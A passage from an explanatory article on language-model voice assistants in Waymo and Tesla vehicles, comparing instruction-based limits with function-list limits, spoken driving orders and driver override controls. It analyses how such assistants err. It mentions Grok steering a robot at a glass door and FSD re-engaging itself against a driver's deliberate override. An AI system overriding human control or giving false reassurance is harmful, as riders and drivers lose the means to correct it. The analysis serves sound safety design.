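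The Ojai's screens could make the pullover button harder to find. A rider alone in the right rear seat gets full controls on the nearest screen, while the other two may show only a simplified view of the trip. Calm Mode dims the screen and removes most of the information. Waymo doesn't mention whether the pullover button stays visible in these views. The button should stay visible, because a rider who needs it may not remember which menu it is in.

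Shouting probably won't help either. In the prototype, the microphones were active only during a conversation with Gemini or a support call. This protects riders' privacy, but a rider has to press something before the microphones can pick up "stop".

### Limits in the instructions and limits in the functions

Waymo's instructions for the prototype ran to more than 1,200 lines and covered situations from jokes to lost tempers. For example, if a rider asked the model to go faster, it had to answer that it couldn't control the speed, and it could offer to check the arrival time. Because this limit is an instruction, it works only if the model follows it.

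Wong also found a list of 12 functions that the model could call. They turned the cabin lights on and off, changed or paused the music, read and set the temperature and fan speed, looked up the car's location, and called rider support. The available functions limited what the model could do, since none of them changed the car's speed or route or stopped it.

Both limits covered requests to drive faster, but they have very different effects when the model makes a mistake. If the model ignores its instructions and says it will speed up, the rider hears something false, but the car's speed stays the same because the model has no function for changing it. If Waymo had included such a function and only told the model not to use it, the same mistake would have made the car go faster.

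| What the prototype was not supposed to do | What prevented it | What could happen if the model erred |
|---|---|---|
| Change the speed or route | An instruction, and no function for it | A false promise |
| Pay for something | An instruction, and no function for it | A request for the rider's card number |
| Handle an emergency by itself | An instruction, despite a function that calls support | An unwanted call, or talk that delays a necessary one |
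| Explain what the Waymo Driver had just done | An instruction only | An invented explanation |

As with Boston Dynamics' tour guide, a list of functions limits the model only if the software that receives its calls rejects calls to any other function. Wong's discovery shows which functions Waymo offered the model, but it doesn't show how strictly the car enforced the list.

Even a well-enforced list doesn't limit what the model says, which can also affect safety. Waymo told the prototype to comfort riders who made nervous remarks such as "That seems close" and to assure them that the Waymo Driver saw all around the vehicle. This is probably the right answer most of the time, but an assistant that can't see the road can't distinguish a nervous rider from one who has noticed a real danger. Its reassurance may also make a rider wait longer before pressing "Pull over".

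The word "stop" caused a similar problem. Waymo's scripts handled "stop here" and "let me out" sensibly, by directing the rider to the pullover button or the app. But they treated "stop" alone as a way to end the conversation, and the scripted reply explained which button closes the assistant. A frightened rider is more likely to shout one word than a full sentence, and shouldn't have to depend on the model to work out the meaning from context, even though it might have done so.

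Waymo told TechCrunch that features like those in the prototype might never reach riders. Unlike the prototype, the released assistant can request a pullover. Waymo's description suggests that it also has less information about the drive than the prototype, which had a script that assumed the location function could return the car's current speed. The change to the function list seems sensible, but it shows that such a list protects people only until somebody extends it. Each new function, like the first 12, needs to be assessed for the worst that could happen if the model called it at the wrong moment.

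The prototype used a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which normally runs in the cloud. If the released assistant also runs in the cloud, a spoken request to pull over fails when the connection drops. The screen button may well keep working, since the request only has to travel within the car, but Waymo hasn't confirmed this.

### How Grok gained access to the route

In Tesla's cars, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and follows a route, but a person in the driver's seat must watch the road and be ready to take over. The voice assistant is Grok, a language model from Musk's company xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

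Grok could only talk when Tesla added the assistant to its cars in July 2025. It "does not issue commands to your car", according to the release notes quoted in Electrek's *Tesla launches new software update with Grok* (2025). Grok ran through the car's entertainment computer and needed a paid data plan or Wi-Fi.

Owners already had an older set of voice commands for functions such as wipers and mirrors. On its support page *Voice Commands*, Tesla excludes anything related to driving, such as shifting gear. According to the manual chapter of the same name, some commands work only in Park, including the one for Sentry Mode, which guards a parked car. Some permissions therefore depend on the car's state, but Tesla doesn't specify whether two other commands on the same list, turning off the wipers and folding the mirrors, work at speed. Losing the wipers in heavy rain could be very dangerous.

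In December 2025, Tesla gave Grok access to its cars' navigation. Tesla North's *Tesla’s New Grok Feature Lets You Drive by Voice* (2025) describes a driver asking for the grocery store, then coffee, then home, and Grok entering the stops in that order. Grok could also remove or rearrange stops during the trip. The feature still needed a data connection in February 2026, according to Tessie's *Version 2026.2.6* (2026).

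With FSD engaged, the car follows a new route by itself, so changing the destination indirectly controls where it drives. If Grok wrongly removes a stop, the car may take the next turn instead of going straight. This gives Grok more influence over driving than Gemini has in a Waymo. But FSD still controls lane choice and braking, and a new destination shouldn't make it run a red light.

Keeping the language model from steering the car was wise. An xAI co-founder identified the model behind the feature as Grok 4.1 Fast, which sent a Unitree Go2 robot charging at a glass door when Berman and colleagues let it steer. A similar error in the car would more likely have caused a detour.

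The third step came in July 2026. Electrek's *Tesla's 2026 Summer Update* (2026) lists phone calls, music, climate control and the glovebox among Grok's new functions. Earlier that year, Tesla had added the wake phrase "Hey Grok" so drivers no longer had to press a button first.

Teslarati's *Tesla Summer Update begins rolling out* (2026) reports that drivers can adjust "anything from climate to driving settings" by speaking to Grok. Tesla's release notes don't mention driving settings, and Teslarati doesn't name any, so the phrase may just be loose wording. It would matter a great deal if drivers could change the speed profile by voice, because the profile determines how fast FSD drives and how often it changes lanes. The profiles range from Sloth, the default on the Model S, to Mad Max.

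In version 15, Tesla also made its driver-attention monitoring less strict in the faster profiles. If Grok could select these profiles, one misheard sentence could both make the car drive faster and relax that monitoring. Drivers can already change the profile with a scroll button on the steering wheel, so there is little reason to let them do it by voice.

### Spoken driving orders are late

In June 2026, a Tesla owner asked Musk for a way to talk to the car as you would to an Uber driver. Musk replied that this would be possible in "about 3 months or so", according to Electrek's *Tesla teases new FSD features*, which gives "turn right here" and "drop us off here" as example commands. DROIDS Newsletter's *Musk says Tesla FSD will get Grok voice controls by fall* (2026) says Grok would pass the driver's intention to FSD's planning software. In the same exchange, Musk said it was "just a bit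 too early" for fully integrated voice control.

In July, another owner suggested orders such as "the white house on the left, just past that SUV". Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, replied "Working on it" but gave no date, as Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Slips* (2026) reports.

Three months from June was September, but Tesla didn't appear to have released the feature by early December. The company began rolling out FSD version 15 to a first group of owners on 21 November. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes, which include no spoken driving orders. A wider release is due in December, along with Tesla's annual holiday update. Lautier (2026), in *Tesla : le FSD v15 arrive pour Noël*, lists several unconfirmed features that people have found in the software's code, including a personalised wake phrase for Grok, but no orders to turn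 or stop.

Tesla drivers are getting control by touch before voice. Version 15 of FSD replaces the on-screen graphics with Reality View, a generated video of the car's surroundings as if from a camera above it. Musk said tapping a point in this view sends the car there, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), but one owner found that choosing a spot worked only after disengaging FSD. Musk has since promised an update that makes the feature work more fully. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) puts the update within one to two weeks of late November.

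Touch is an easier place to start because a tap identifies an exact point, whereas "here" has moved by the time the car understands it. Suppose a Tesla is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), needs two seconds to interpret "turn right here", and then slows to 15 km/h (4.2 m/s) for the corner at a comfortable 2 m/s². All three assumptions are guesses. The distance it needs is

$$13.9 \times 2 + \frac{13.9^2 - 4.2^2}{2 \times 2} \approx 72\ \text{m}$$

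The driver would have to speak about 70 metres before the corner, and there may be another side street in between. The car would then have to guess which street the driver meant, or ask, which would take even longer.

Tesla's turn signal is already a better control for this order. On city streets, a driver can switch it on while FSD is driving to tell the car to turn in that direction, and cancel the signal to cancel the turn, according to the manual chapter in Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*. The driver doesn't have to look at a screen or wait for a reply, and other road users can see what the car is about to do.

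Choosing a spot by tapping the screen has a different weakness, because the picture doesn't exactly match what the car's cameras detect. If the generated view leaves out a low bollard, the driver may choose a spot that isn't free. FSD still has to detect the bollard on the way, and so does the driver, who has just been looking at the screen.

### How a driver takes over

A Tesla driver can override FSD in several ways, none of which needs a network or a language model:

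| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Brake pedal | Ends FSD and slows the car |
| Steering wheel | Ends FSD when the driver takes over steering |
| Right scroll button on the wheel | Ends FSD, and the driver has to take over |
| Gear stalk, on cars that have one | Ends FSD when the driver moves it upward |
| Accelerator | Speeds the car up, for example if it hesitates at a junction |

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* support page describes the stalk, and the manual describes the other controls. FSD also disengages if someone opens a door, the driver unbuckles the seat belt, or a camera loses visibility. If the driver keeps ignoring warnings, the car eventually makes a slower stop, sounding a continuous chime and turning on its hazard lights.

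The brake pedal is the best of these because one familiar movement both cancels the automation and slows the car, which is what a frightened person wants. In this respect it is better than any of the stop controls on the robots. If Tesla adds spoken driving orders, an attentive driver will still be able to brake quickly when the car mishears one.

That condition may become harder to meet as FSD improves. Electrek cites crowdsourced data from mid-2026 that suggest about one critical intervention every 3,000 miles. Tesla says version 15 improved the rate 25-fold but does not define a critical intervention. If both figures measured the same thing, the interval would now be 75,000 miles, and somebody who drives 12,000 miles a year would need to intervene about once every six years. Few people stay alert for something that rare. Tesla sensibly recommends practising disengagement away from other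 traffic, but most owners probably won't do it.

Since September, the car can also override the driver. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving can now take over manual driving* reports that FSD may switch itself on to steer around an obstacle when braking alone may not be enough. It may also engage if the driver seems heavily distracted or has disengaged it by accident. Re-engaging could save someone who bumps the scroll button without noticing, but the software has to infer whether the driver meant to disengage it. If it wrongly infers an accident, it undoes a deliberate override. Presumably the driver can brake again. Tesla hasn't said whether owners can turn the feature off.

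### Stopping a car that has no pedals

The Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat driverless taxi, has none of these controls. It has no steering wheel or pedals. It has carried passengers in Austin since September and more recently in Dallas. Tesla planned to deliver the first few to private buyers in December 2026.

Tesla doesn't appear to have published a clear account of how a passenger can stop a Cybercab. Passengers can probably use a button on the screen, the phone app, a call to Tesla, or a spoken request, much as in a Waymo. All of these would send a request to software, whereas a brake pedal lets a person slow the car directly.

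Musk told shareholders on 3 December that remote operators currently help when a Cybercab gets stuck, according to Sözcü's *Otomotiv devi fabrikalarında seri üretime geçiyor* (2026). MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026) adds that Tesla is cautious about sales because owners will need software tools to recover a stuck car themselves. Neither account covers stopping a moving car, which is much harder than helping one that has already stopped.

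A lost connection probably wouldn't stop the Cybercab from driving safely. Elluswamy has described its satellite link as mainly for navigation, customer service and fleet management, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Unsupervised FSD future likely to bring Starlink to every model*. But the passenger would lose access to the remote operator, and perhaps to Grok, while the car might be in an isolated area.

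Teslarati suggests that Grok will be particularly useful in the Cybercab because the car has no buttons inside. Voice control is reasonable for setting the temperature, but using it to stop the car would make the least dependable control the most prominent one and leave the passenger with no better fallback. A physical button that sends a pullover request to the driving computer, without going through the touchscreen or a network, would cost little. It still wouldn't be as good as a brake pedal, because it would depend on the driving computer working. A passenger who distrusts that computer needs a separate system that can bring the car to a controlled stop.

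### Whether people should be able to direct a car by speaking

The strongest argument for keeping Gemini separate from the Waymo Driver is that nobody in the car is responsible for correcting a mistake. Riders may be children, drunk or asleep, and most have never read anything about the vehicle. If a rider gets Gemini to do something foolish, the Waymo Driver should be unaffected as long as Gemini can send it only a pullover request. Waymo can also replace Gemini with a newer model without retesting how the car drives, whereas with direct spoken control, every new language model could change how the car responds to the same words.

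Keeping the assistant separate from the driving has a drawback, because riders sometimes have information that the car lacks. They may recognise a flooded underpass, or see someone they want to avoid at the drop-off point. In the prototype, a rider who wanted to be dropped off on the other side of the street had to request it in the app. This is a nuisance for most people and a serious obstacle for someone who is blind or can't use their hands easily. Adding one function that lets Gemini change the drop-off point would solve much of this, and the Waymo Driver could still reject unsafe stopping places.

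Tesla has a better case for spoken orders than Waymo, since a licensed driver is supposed to be watching and can brake. Musk says that parking at the destination is by far the most common reason for drivers to intervene. Saying "Take the space by the door" would let them keep their eyes on the car park instead of looking at a screen to tap a picture. But talking to the car might encourage drivers to treat it as a chauffeur, even though Tesla still holds them responsible for everything it does.

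More useful spoken orders require a closer connection between the voice assistant and the driving software. To find the white house past the SUV, for example, the assistant needs camera images or a description of the scene from the driving software. Gemini in a Waymo has neither, so it couldn't act on such an order even if Waymo allowed it. Some Chinese cars are further along. Electrek reported in 2025 that the assistant in Xiaomi's YU7 could operate parts of the car and use images from its camera.

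Chinese carmakers let their voice assistants control car functions before Tesla did. TechRadar's *Tesla's Summer Update makes Grok the smart assistant* notes that many of these assistants have long been able to operate important functions and open windows, and Electrek reports that this is now standard even in cheaper models. Opening a window is easier to make safe than turning into a side street. The car can wait to open a window until it has interpreted the request, and refusing the request in certain gears or at certain speeds is usually enough to make it safe. A command to turn is only useful while the car is moving, so a rule that requires Park would make it unusable.

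The driving software therefore has to treat a spoken order as a request and check it against the traffic. If a driver says "turn right here" and a cyclist is alongside, FSD should let the cyclist pass first or take the next street. It should also ignore orders that would break a traffic rule, such as turning the wrong way into a one-way street. Tesla hasn't explained how it will handle these cases. Direct spoken control could be nearly as safe as keeping the language model separate from the driving software if the planner weighs requests this way, but a planner that simply obeyed them would also act on the language model's mistakes.

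It also matters who is speaking. A child in the back seat could say "turn right here" as a joke, or a passenger could say it to someone on the phone. Lautier mentions speculation that Tesla will let Grok distinguish between seats, which would let the car accept driving orders only from the driver's seat. For more certainty, the car could require the driver to hold a button on the wheel while giving an order. That would be slower than using the wake phrase, but a driver in a hurry could use the turn signal or the brake instead.

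The assistant's reply should be based on what the driving software has decided, not on what the language model expects it to decide. Otherwise Grok might announce a right turn while FSD drives straight on, and the driver, having just heard the turn confirmed, would have less reason to reach for the wheel.
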